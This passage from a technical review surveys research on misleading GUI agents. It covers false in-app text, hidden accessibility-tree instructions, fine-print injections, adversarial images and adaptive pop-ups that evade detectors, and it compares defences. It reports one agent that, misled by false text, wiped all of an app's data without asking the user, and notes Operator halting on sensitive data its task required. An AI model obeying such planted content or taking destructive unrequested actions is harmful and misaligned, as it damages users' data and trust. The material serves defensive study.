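UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 56.0-point fall is far larger than its 13.0% miss rate after one round of decoy icons, but it reflects a different weakness. The models had trouble working out which element the instruction described, even though the instruction was correct and the screen contained no decoy.

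Even so, the two kinds of error can overlap. A relational instruction mentions a second element, and an agent may click that one because its text matches. The researchers describe a similar mistake, in which a model clicks a "First Name" label instead of the field below it, but they don't count how often it happened. If many of the wrong clicks landed on the second element, then the models were making text-matching errors as well as struggling with positions.

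Training had a mixed effect. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with much more training on interfaces, which raised its score on direct instructions but lowered its score on relational ones by 10 points. GTA1-7B was built from UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further training that rewarded correct clicks, and it did far better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B reasoned in writing first, its score fell by 48.7 points instead of 63.3.

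### How much a changed appearance matters

The same experiment shows why a miss on an altered screen isn't proof that something misled the agent. The researchers changed the pages' visual style and reordered some buttons, without adding anything false. Across all models and instructions, 698 of 4,680 results (14.9%) changed. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 1.2 percentage points.

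With direct instructions, restyling changed 11.2% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's results and lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. This implies that 6.8% of the results went from right to wrong and 4.4% from wrong to right. The model was right 91.0% of the time before restyling, so about 7% of its right answers became wrong. A test that counted only these new errors would make restyling look much more harmful than the 2.4-point drop does.

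In the decoy test, one attempt with chosen icons made the same model miss on 6.2% of the screens it had got right. So an ordinary change of style can cause about as many new misses as a deliberate attempt to mislead the model. The comparison is rough because the screens differ, and the decoy test kept only those that two models had already handled correctly, so it could only find changes for the worse. The number of decoy clicks is a much better measure of the icons' effect than the number of misses.

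Zooming out was more clearly harmful. At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.9 points, depending on the model and instruction type, and about twice as many results got worse as got better. Smaller elements are harder to hit, but the researchers also saw models click where the target would have been before the zoom. Those models had apparently learned to associate elements with particular places.

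Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenHaystack*, tested the effect of position directly by moving the same icon around a screen while keeping the instruction the same. They found regions where each model was unusually unreliable, then shifted real screenshots so that the target moved into or out of those regions. Moving it in lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving it out raised accuracy by 8.1. Shifts that kept the target in the same type of region changed accuracy by less than 1 point. In the rail app, a new banner could push the Buy button into one of these regions and cause a miss, even if the agent ignored the banner.

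### Seventeen ways to describe one element

Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, looked at the instruction in more detail. Their GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark has 100 Windows screenshots and 1,712 instructions, or about 17 correct descriptions for the same element on each screen. One description might use the element's appearance, while another says which icons are on either side of it. These are the shares of clicks that missed:

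| Model | All descriptions | Clear descriptions, reworded | Window on a larger background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 73.1% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 87.9% |

The middle column covers spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases. Most models handled these well, so their errors came mainly from the kind of clue in the description rather than its wording. The gap between the first two columns somewhat overstates this, because the researchers reworded only the clearest descriptions.

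The last column shows results for the original screenshot placed as a smaller window on a desktop background. None of the added content gave false information about the target, but Operator's misses more than doubled. The smaller target and the extra clutter could each have contributed. Cropping the screen around the target didn't solve the problem, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's misses rose to 33.2%. A crop makes the target easier to see, but it can also remove context that the agent needs to identify it.

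The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for elements that were easy to confuse with others, so these miss rates are probably higher than they would be for typical buttons. The rates also don't show how many misses hit a similar element nearby.

### Distractions during whole tasks

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 42 kinds of everyday disturbance, including pop-ups, promotions, delays and fake controls, affected agents on 207 complete tasks instead of single clicks. Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's computer-use agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three tries at a task and passed if any of them succeeded.

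All seven agents completed fewer tasks with the disturbances. The relative fall ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. The largest figure comes from only 35 phone tasks, of which AppAgent completed 14 without disturbances and 3 with them. On the web tasks, the largest fall was 42.9%.

Changes to the screen's appearance caused the smallest relative fall, 16.0%. The fall was 23.1% when controls behaved unexpectedly, 26.7% when content was misleading or ambiguous, and 35.3% when delays or interruptions affected timing. These categories mix different problems, so they don't isolate the effect of decoys. For example, a pop-up can both attract a click and cover the button the agent needs.

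The disturbances also made the Claude agent take unsafe actions more often. The share of runs in which it avoided the actions that annotators had marked as unsafe fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

Agents that succeeded despite a disturbance often took different steps to get there. The researchers counted the changes needed to turn the steps an agent took without the disturbance into the steps it took with it, then divided by the number of steps it took without it. For successful runs, the result was 0.24 when the disturbance was a shadow on the screen and 1.40 when it was a fake search bar. Some of that difference could be ordinary variation between runs, but the fake search bar seems to have caused long detours even when agents finished the task.

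## Experiment 5: misleading content inside phone apps and web pages

An agent often has to read posts, product listings and messages to do its job. Unlike the decoy icons in Experiment 4, these can contain claims and instructions. Suppose the rail app lets passengers comment on each train, and one passenger falsely writes that ticket sales have closed. An agent that believes the comment will give up, even though the Buy button works and the fare is under the limit.

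Comparing the screenshot with the accessibility tree would expose the conflicts in Experiment 3, but it doesn't help here because the passenger's false comment about the tickets appears in both. Agreement between them helps confirm that the agent has read the comment correctly, but it isn't evidence that the comment is true, since both copies come from the same passenger. The agent would need other information, such as who wrote the comment or whether the app still accepts a booking.

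### False posts and listings on a phone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, tested agents on this kind of content with a tool called AgentHazard. The tool runs on the phone, waits for a chosen element to appear, and draws new text over it in a matching style. It also makes the same change in the structure, so the screen and the structure match. The researchers assumed the attacker was an ordinary seller or user, who can write posts and product descriptions but can't alter the app or the phone.

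The researchers ran seven agents on 58 live tasks in eight apps. Most agents ran with more than one model, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, for a total of 15 agent-model combinations. For a more controlled test, the researchers also wrote 840 single-step tasks for 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps. The misleading rate is the share of cases in which the agent took the specific action the researchers wanted the text to cause, which was pressing something, leaving the screen or ending the task early.

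These are the average results on the live tasks:

| False content | Misleading rate | Pressing | Leaving | Ending the task | Fall in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 9.8% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 3.9 points |
| Instruction tied to the task | 24.8% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 30.6% | 8.5 points |
| Written by people | 28.8% | 34.9% | 8.5% | 43.1% | 9.9 points |

Tying the instruction to the task made much more difference than having people write the text. A program filled in the task-related instructions from a template, so an attacker needs little skill to get most of the effect. People often wrote their text to look like a notice from the app or the phone. Their text was better than the template text at getting agents to press something or stop, but worse at getting them to leave the screen.

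The falls in success rate look small partly because the agents completed only 25.9% of the tasks with unaltered content, so a fall of 9.9 points is about 38% of those successes. The largest fall was 36.2 points, from 48.3% to about 12%, for UGround with GPT-4o, with human-written text meant to make it end its task early. The highest misleading rate was 73.3%, for Aria UI with GPT-4o-mini, also with text meant to end the task.

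Some of the drop in success may come from missing information rather than deception, because AgentHazard covers the element's original text, which can include a name or title the agent needs. This could explain why, with GPT-4o, success fell by 26.8 points for T3A, which reads only the structure, but by 19.6 points for M3A, which also gets the screenshot. Both started at 45.8%, and T3A followed the human-written misleading content less often than M3A (22.2% against 34.1%). Testing harmless text in the same place would have shown how much of the drop came from covering the original.

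The misleading rate can also miss serious harm, because it counts only the action the researchers chose in advance. In one task, a user wanted to delete a single recipe, and false text said the task wasn't possible. Instead of stopping or carrying on, the agent decided that the app was broken and, without asking the user, cleared all of the app's data in the phone's settings, which deleted every recipe.

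Repeating the false text didn't help the attacker. With M3A and GPT-4o on 18 tasks, the misleading rate for pressing something was 38.9% with one copy and 33.3% with five. Liu and colleagues suggest that repetition may make an agent suspicious, but the difference is only one task. When they mixed text aimed at all three actions, the rate rose to 83.3%. Part of that rise is expected because the agent then had three ways to go wrong. If the three actions occurred independently at M3A's separate rates on the full set of tasks, about 75% of runs would include at least one.

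The false text was also harder to spot than a pop-up. GPT-4o-mini checked screenshots for anything that the app or phone couldn't have produced. It flagged 98.3% of the screens with pop-ups, 37.9% of those with AgentHazard's text and 10.3% of the unaltered ones. It had instructions to ignore the user's task, so it couldn't flag a comment as irrelevant to that task.

Some of the live tests give the attacker more control than a stranger would have. One published example replaces the title of a note in Markor, a note-taking app, and widens the title's box to fit the new text. A stranger could probably set that title only by sharing a file with the user, and couldn't resize the box. The screenshots from shopping and social media apps are closer to the threat the researchers describe.

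### What the screenshot adds

Liu and colleagues used those screenshots to compare models that received the structure, the picture or both. All scores are percentages, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Input | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, false content | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | structure | 62.5 | 40.4 | 29.2 |
| | screenshot | 72.6 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
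| | both | 70.9 | 32.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | structure | 55.6 | 37.0 | 37.3 |
| | screenshot | 68.2 | 29.6 | 52.6 |
| | both | 67.6 | 19.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | structure | 72.7 | 63.1 | 16.3 |
| | screenshot | 73.1 | 59.7 | 21.8 |
| | both | 82.3 | 64.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | structure | 64.5 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | structure | 62.8 | 54.0 | 23.6 |

Adding the screenshot to the structure raised accuracy on unaltered screens by 8 to 12 points, but it also raised the misleading rate by 7 to 24 points. Claude was the most resistant model with every kind of input. When the content was false, only Claude did better with both sources than with the structure alone, and the difference was slight.

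Repetition explains little of the rise in GPT-4o's misleading rate, which was already 42.3% with the screenshot alone, although Barua and colleagues' formula would predict that the same false text is more persuasive when it arrives twice. Liu and colleagues suggest that models accept content in a picture more readily than content given as text. They didn't test this separately, and each kind of input came with a different agent design, which could also affect the result.

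The screenshot can still be worth including. Based on these scores, it would lower GPT-4o's overall accuracy only if false content appeared on more than about 52% of screens. But the 52% figure doesn't account for the severity of errors, and an action chosen by an attacker is likely to do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### The April 2026 version

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a larger version of the study under the title *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*. The main figures changed as follows:

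| | 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Live tasks | 58 in 8 apps | 122 in 12 apps |
| Agents | 7 | 6 |
| Commercial apps in the screenshot set | 14 | 33 |
| Average misleading rate, live tasks | 28.8% (human-written content) | 42.0% |
| Average misleading rate, screenshots | 33.9% | 36.1% |

The 33.9% figure is the plain average of the misleading rates in the previous table. The higher rate on live tasks doesn't mean that agents became easier to mislead, because the tasks, agents and models all changed. The newer version also doesn't separate bare instructions from task-related ones, so the 2025 figures are still the best guide to how much the wording matters.

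The newest models in the 2026 version are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Screenshots made models easier to mislead, though Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. The false text averaged about 10 tokens, roughly a short sentence. Text written by a language model misled agents about as often as text written by people. Training a model on examples of false content reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

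### Text that only the agent can see

AgentHazard leaves out hidden text because a stranger usually can't add invisible elements to someone else's app, though the app's own developer can. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, built an Android app that showed ordinary text to the user while its accessibility tree contained an extra entry with an instruction. They compared the hidden instruction with instructions in seven places that a user can see, such as notifications and calendar entries.

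Each instruction told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. The build number is harmless and the agent only had to report it, so the test measures whether outside text can redirect an agent, not whether private data reaches an attacker.

The August 2026 study covered two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. Both frameworks rely mainly on the accessibility tree. The table shows how often the agent did everything the instruction asked, over 20 runs per figure for MobileRun and five for Mobile-Use:

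| Location of the instruction | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden entry in the accessibility tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page's terms and conditions | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact's details | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the same app | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
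| Calendar entry | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |

The hidden instruction was one of the most effective attacks, although its wording was much the same as that of the notification and the overlays. The user had asked for a summary of the app's content, so the agent may have treated the hidden entry as part of the content to summarise. With Mobile-Use and Qwen, the attack fully succeeded in two of five runs, but in four of the five the agent took at least one step the user hadn't authorised.

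Hidden text appears in the element information but not in the screenshot, so the two sources disagree, unlike with a false comment, which appears in both. But adding screenshots barely changed how often the agent followed the hidden instruction. MobileRun with Gemma followed it in 9 of 10 runs without screenshots and 10 of 10 with them. With Qwen, the counts were 7 and 6.

Screenshots sometimes helped agents resist visible instructions. When MobileRun used a separate planning step, Gemma followed the instructions in 31 of 35 runs without screenshots and 18 of 35 with screenshots. Without that step, adding screenshots raised the count slightly, from 29 to 31. Deivasigamani and colleagues therefore describe screenshots as extra context rather than a reliable defence.

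The paper reports that attacks on MobileRun succeeded 82% of the time overall with Gemma and 54% with Qwen. These rates include a ninth test, in which the researchers altered a guidance file that never appears on the screen. That attack succeeded every time, and without it the rates are 80% and 49%.

Mobile-Use was safer than the closest MobileRun setting with Qwen (15% against 45%) but less safe with Gemma (75% against 57.5%). The MobileRun rates are for the eight tests of screen content, using screenshots and a planning step. This setting is the closest match because Mobile-Use always receives screenshots and splits the work between several agents. Mobile-Use also looks safer overall, but these design differences make that comparison less direct. Each test had five runs, so small differences mean little, and settings pages left open from earlier runs may have made some later attacks easier.

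### Fine print and people

Asking the user to check the content may not help if the user would make the same mistake. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared six agents with 39 people. One agent was OpenAI's Operator, and the other five ran on the open-source framework Browser Use, each with a different model: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3. These systems came out between May 2024 and March 2025.

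The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites and altered the pages for each task in six ways, which made 234 pages. The agents tried all of them, and each person tried six. The people and the agents used the same invented personal details, which the researchers told them to protect.

The fine-print attack hid an instruction in a long privacy policy, with a false reason for collecting the data. The others asked for irrelevant private data in a form, added a phishing link, selected a paid subscription in advance, pressed the user to subscribe, or added a link that froze the page. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

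| | Fine print | Private data | Phishing link | Preselected subscription | Pressure to subscribe | Freezing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% | 38% | 97% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% | 38% | 87% | 3% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% | 28% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
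| People | 90% | 74% | 38% | 77% | 69% | 10% |

People did worse than every agent on the fine print, and 38 of the 39 accepted the policy. The results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different criteria for each group. An agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction, for example by opening a phishing page and entering private data. A person failed by accepting the policy and then entering inappropriate data when prompted. People also had little reason to protect an invented person's details, whatever the researchers told them.

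Chen and colleagues argue that agents fail because they give fine print the same weight as everything else on the page, while people fail because they don't read it. The results are consistent with that, but the researchers didn't test the same instruction in large type. The false reason given in the policy may matter more than where it appears on the page. Most agents were much less likely to enter private data when a form asked for it without explanation, although Claude did so about as often with or without one.

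The paper also reports that people resist preselected subscriptions much better than agents do. That claim depends on which figure for people is right, because the text gives a failure rate of 35.9% and the table gives 76.9%, which would put people between Operator and Claude. The gap is much clearer for pressure to subscribe, where about two-thirds of the people gave in and almost none of the agents did.

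Operator had low rates, but it completed only 26% to 51% of its tasks. It stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met data that might be sensitive, even when the task required that data. Some of the unfinished tasks might have succeeded if a user had been there to answer.

The paper describes all six agents as working from screenshots. That can't be true of DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, as Liu and colleagues note. It presumably read a text version of the page, which would have contained the same false policy, and it did about as badly on the fine print as Claude.

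### Planted images on changing pages

An attacker can also put misleading content in an image without writing any words. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) made small changes to ordinary pictures, such as product photos, so that an agent would try to open a web address the attacker had chosen. The changed pictures should still look normal to a person. The structure would correctly list an image, so comparing the two sources would again not reveal the attack.

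Earlier tests of such images had kept the page nearly the same each time. On a real shopping site, the photo's position and the products around it keep changing. The researchers tested the images on simulated versions of six shopping, social media and music sites, with 1,200 different screens per site. The table shows the average success rates:

| Model | Earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|
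| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% and 8.6% | 16.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% and 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% and 6.8% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% and 11.1% | 50.1% |

A changing page therefore gives some protection against images designed for a fixed page, but much less against images designed for changing pages. The new method's success rate ranged from 8.1% for UI-TARS on one music site to 76.6% for LLaVA on another. The same software generated the pages used to design the images and those used to test them, although with different content, so success on the live sites could be lower.

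The attack also requires access to a model's internal workings, which is available only for open models. All four models are open and date from early 2025 or before. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both based on Qwen2-VL, and images designed for one model in this family sometimes worked on another; those made for OS-Atlas succeeded 19.2% of the time on Qwen2-VL. Zhang and colleagues found no successful transfers in either direction between LLaVA and the other three models.

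## Defences: checking what the agent reads

Comparing the structure with the screenshot can expose a wrong label, but not a false comment that appears in both. No single defence covers both cases. The clearest comparison of defences is a test of wrong labels, in which Zhang and colleagues repeated their label-swap test with no defence and with each of three defences, using the same four open models and the same screens throughout.

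### Four responses to a swapped label

In the rail app, element 14 is Buy and element 15, below it, is Cancel, but the swapped list reverses their labels.

With no defence, the agent answers 15 and presses Cancel.

Telling the agent to trust the screenshot changes only the prompt. The agent may then recognise that Buy is the upper button, but it still has to pick a number from the list, where entry 15 is still labelled "Buy".

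A refusing check runs after the agent has chosen element 15. The software crops the screenshot around that element and prompts the model to check whether the crop shows "Buy". The crop shows "Cancel", so the software blocks the click.

A searching check begins the same way, but when the crop doesn't match, the software looks at the other elements until it finds one that shows "Buy". That is element 14, so the agent presses the right button.

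The table gives results for the MiniWoB++ browser tasks, as ranges across the four models. The wrong-target rate is the share of tests in which the agent pressed the element with the false label. The task-error rate is the share in which it didn't press the right element, so it also includes refusals and clicks on anything else.

| Defence | Wrong target | Task error | Refused | Extra model queries |
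|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refusing check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% | 1 |
| Searching check | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% | 1.8–2.0 |

### Why the instruction helped answers but not clicks

The instruction to trust the screenshot had cut GPT-5.4's Perception-Fusion Gap on web text from 0.51 to 0.05 when the model only had to answer questions. A warning that the structure might be out of date was about as effective. It lowered the share of false answers from 55% to 8%, compared with 10% for the instruction.

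Neither wording helped GPT-5.4 with elements that might be missing from the screen. It gave the structure's answer on 30% of those questions without an instruction, 28% with the instruction to trust the screenshot and 34% with the warning. This result is less certain because nobody had confirmed that every element in the 50 questions was absent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on clicks to the action format. That is plausible, but the model changed along with the task, since GPT-5.4 answered the questions and the four open models did the clicking. The open models might also be worse at following the instruction. Running GPT-5.4 on the clicks with the same instruction would help separate the two explanations.

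The instruction could also do harm when the structure is the better source. A correct structure helped the models when the text in the screenshot was too blurred to read, and an agent told to ignore the structure might lose that help.

### Refusing or searching

Only the searching check lowered both error rates, but it led to about twice as many wrong clicks as the refusing check. With the refusing check, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 77% of the time, clicked a wrong element 23% of the time and never clicked the right one. With the searching check, it clicked the right element 44% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time. Half of those wrong clicks landed on the element with the false label.

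The better choice therefore depends on how much a wrong click costs. Let w be the cost of a wrong click and r the cost of a refusal. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the expected costs when the labels are false are

searching: 0.56w

refusing: 0.23w + 0.77r

Searching is better than refusing only if a wrong click does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a refusal. The same calculation gives limits of 1.7 to 2.1 times for the other three models. If the agent is choosing between tabs on a page, a wrong click may do no more harm than a refusal. If it is buying a ticket, a wrong click could easily do far more than twice as much harm, and refusing would be better.

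Most labels are true, so the errors a defence causes on ordinary screens matter at least as much as the errors it prevents. When the list was true, the searching check kept the error rate in the browser within 4 percentage points of the rate without a defence. The refusing check blocked correct clicks, which raised the error rate to between 6% and 10% in the browser and to as much as 48% on the Android phone.

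The searching check was also much weaker on the phone, where screens hold more elements. Task errors fell from 94–98% to 68–94%, and the wrong-target rate from 66–95% to 55–77%. The check needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action. Xu estimated that asking a model to look at the screen again takes about 5 seconds. Questions about small crops are probably quicker, but several of them would still give the screen more time to change before the click.

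Both checks worked better on leftover entries, which appear in the structure but not on the screen. Without a defence, agents in the browser pressed such an entry in 69% to 95% of tests. They did so in 3% to 7% of tests with the searching check and in none with the refusing check. The crop for a leftover entry shows something else or nothing, so it may be easier to reject than a crop of a real button with the wrong name.

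The searching check relies on the positions in the list. If those are wrong, the software crops the wrong part of the screen and may reject the right element. Zhang and colleagues leave that case out of their defence. The check also confirms only that the button looks like the one the agent wants, so a decoy with the word "Buy" on it would pass. It wouldn't detect that the fare beside the Buy button had risen to £17.90, or that a passenger's comment about ticket sales was false.

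### Training agents on false content

When false content appears in both sources, the agent has to learn to doubt text it has read correctly. Liu and colleagues tried to teach this in *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, the April 2026 version of their AgentHazard study. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screens with misleading text, each paired with the right action, and compared it with a copy trained only on ordinary screens.

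| Training | Success, unaltered screens | Success, false content | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 6.1% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary screens | 44.6% | 7.5% | 74.6% |
| Screens with false content | 43.0% | 24.5% | 30.6% |

Ordinary training made the model four times as successful on unaltered screens but also easier to mislead. Compared with ordinary training, training on false content more than halved how often the model was misled and lowered success on unaltered screens by only 1.6 points. The model still followed the false text almost a third of the time.

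The test screens were harder than usual because the training examples came from screens that GPT and Claude models had handled correctly, which left mostly screens they had failed on for the test. The success rates are probably worse than they would be on typical screens. But the false content in training and testing came from the same framework, and nobody rewrote it to get past the trained model. An attacker who did that might succeed more often.

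The commercial agent UI-TARS-1.5 had a misleading rate of 8.8% on live tasks, while every other combination of agent and model in the study was above 31%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on graphical interfaces taught it to choose actions from an element's attributes instead of its particular text. But ordinary training on interfaces raised the misleading rate in their own experiment, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. UI-TARS-1.5 had different and much more extensive training, and the study doesn't show which part of it helped.

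### Turning untrusted text into a picture

Another defence keeps the content unchanged but gives it to the model in a different form. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose Pictionary, a method that turns untrusted text into an image of black letters on a white background. The user's request stays as text. The model can still read the content, but it should be less likely to obey an instruction in it.

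They first gave six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", one as text and the other as an image. Depending on the model, the text was followed 2 to 300 times as often as the image. When given only one instruction, the models followed it almost every time in either form, so they could read the images.

The researchers then attacked agents that worked with tools such as email and banking software. They pooled the attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. The table shows how often at least one attack from the pool worked on a set of banking tasks:

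| Model | Content as text | Content as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence made a large difference for three models and almost none for the others. The percentages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 match whole numbers of cases out of 42, which suggests that each model improved by one case.

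Across three models, success fell by no more than 2.1 points on customer-service tasks, but two of the three lost 9 and 10 points on a set of programming tasks, because a single misread character can ruin an edit to a program. A GUI agent could fail in the same way if it misread a character in an element's identifier or a booking reference.

### Does that fit the evidence on text and pictures?

This defence depends on which instruction a model will follow. The experiments where models repeated false text instead of what a picture showed tested which fact a model would report, so their results are only superficially similar to these. Barua and colleagues' formula for combining text and picture evidence covers only the reporting of facts. Several of their models gave pictures more weight than text, but a model could do that and still follow instructions mainly from text.

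The AgentHazard results are harder to reconcile with the defence. In the April 2026 version, GPT-5 followed false content 11.5% of the time with only the structure, 16.6% with only the screenshot and 24.5% with both. For GPT-4o, the rates were 47.6%, 50.8% and 63.2%. If instructions were always less effective in an image, the rates should have been lower with only the screenshot than with only the structure.

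The kind of picture may explain the difference. A page of black text on white looks like a document, while the same words in a screenshot sit inside the app the agent is using and can look like one of its notices. Some of AgentHazard's text also misled agents with a false claim, such as that the task was impossible, instead of an order. Pictionary keeps the content readable, so there is little reason to expect it to make a false claim less believable.

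Training also seems to affect how often attacks succeed. In the open model Qwen3.5-9B, instruction training raised the success rate of attacks in text from 2.4% to 69.0%, but of attacks in images only from 0% to 4.8%. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three other models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They warn that training a model to operate interfaces could have the same effect.

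The defence therefore suits agents that read emails, documents or web pages as text. The researchers acknowledge that it offers no protection when the false content is already in a screenshot. Judging by AgentHazard, giving the agent a screenshot instead of the screen's structure doesn't replace the defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and fail once an attacker knows how it works. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session had expired. Their buttons led to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asked for permissions. The screenshot didn't show where a button led.

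The attacker was a language model that received a description of the defence and had up to ten attempts to get past it. After each attempt, it saw how the defence or the agent had responded. It could rewrite the pop-up's short text and change the background, but not the user's task or the button's destination.

There were three kinds of defence. Detectors such as WARD and SnapGuard look for malicious content on the page. DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. The others add a warning to the agent's prompt or, in In-Context Defense, examples of careful reasoning. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. One received a screenshot and a list of elements, and the other received only a screenshot.

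The table shows how often the agent downloaded the file, typed into the fake form or granted the permission before the defence stopped it. The first figure is for the original pop-ups and the second for the adapted ones.

| Defence | Agent with screenshot and list | Agent with screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
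| DeAction | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 99.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

The other defences were a smaller version of WARD, two more warnings and three simple detectors. They all let through at least 88% of attacks even before the attacker adapted. The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent, averaged over all the defences.

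SnapGuard did well initially partly because the original attack pages happened to be unusually plain, and most of its alarms came from a test of the screenshot's visual complexity. The attacker could put a picture of the real website behind the fake form, which probably accounts for much of the later increase.

Some of the adapted attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks had against undefended ones. So the rewriting probably made the pop-ups more convincing to the agent as well as harder to detect. Testing the adapted pop-ups on undefended agents would have shown how much each effect contributed.

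Hiding the purpose of the button made the pop-ups much harder for WARD-2B to stop, even without adaptation. WARD-2B stopped all of the older pop-ups that openly stated a malicious task, but very few of the new ones, which asked for something a real website might ask for.

### The cost to ordinary tasks

On ordinary pages and pages with a cookie banner, the detectors raised no false alarms in 60 runs with each agent. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the agent that had the list and in 5 of 60 with the other agent. The researchers ended a run at the first alarm, although DeAction normally gives the agent feedback and lets it try again. They also replaced its original model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the results may understate how well it can work.

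Retraining WARD-2B on the new attack pages reduced the original pop-ups' success rate to 0%. But the retrained detector also flagged harmless pop-ups of the same design, 39% of them with the screenshot-only agent and 77% with the other agent. It had apparently learned to recognise the pop-ups' design more than their purpose. The 0% was also measured on the kind of page the detector had trained on, before any attacker had adapted to it.

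Attack pages that had fooled the original agent also worked on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B 84% to 95% of the time, averaged over the defences. All three models are small, so the rates could be much lower for the best agents.

Developers' own tests give some information about stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. This comparison doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent in programming and computer use, without the extra safeguards that protect its products, and warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a newer Anthropic system card, from November, that has its own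 section on prompt injection in agents.

### Matching the defence to the false information

The table sorts the defences by the kind of false information they address. It includes Xu's proposal to compare screenshots just before a click.

| Defence | Mistaken | Outdated | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | Helps with answers about text, but not with clicks by number | Helps with answers if the screenshot is newer than the structure | No help if the screenshot shows the false content |
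| Refusing or searching check | Catches many wrong labels and most leftover entries | Catches an old label if the screenshot is fresh | Catches false labels that appear only in the structure |
| New screenshot just before the click | No help | Catches visible changes | May catch a pop-up timed to appear late |
| Training on false content | Not tested | Not tested | Helps, but leaves a misleading rate of 31% |
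| Text turned into an image | No help | No help | Weakens instructions in text, but not in screenshots |
| Detectors and action checks | No help with labels | No help | Stop many open instructions, but few disguised ones |

Mistaken information is often easier to fix at the source, by giving the interface clear labels and visible states. For outdated information, the most useful fact is when the screenshot and the structure were each captured. An agent that knew which was newer would have a reason to prefer the fare it showed.

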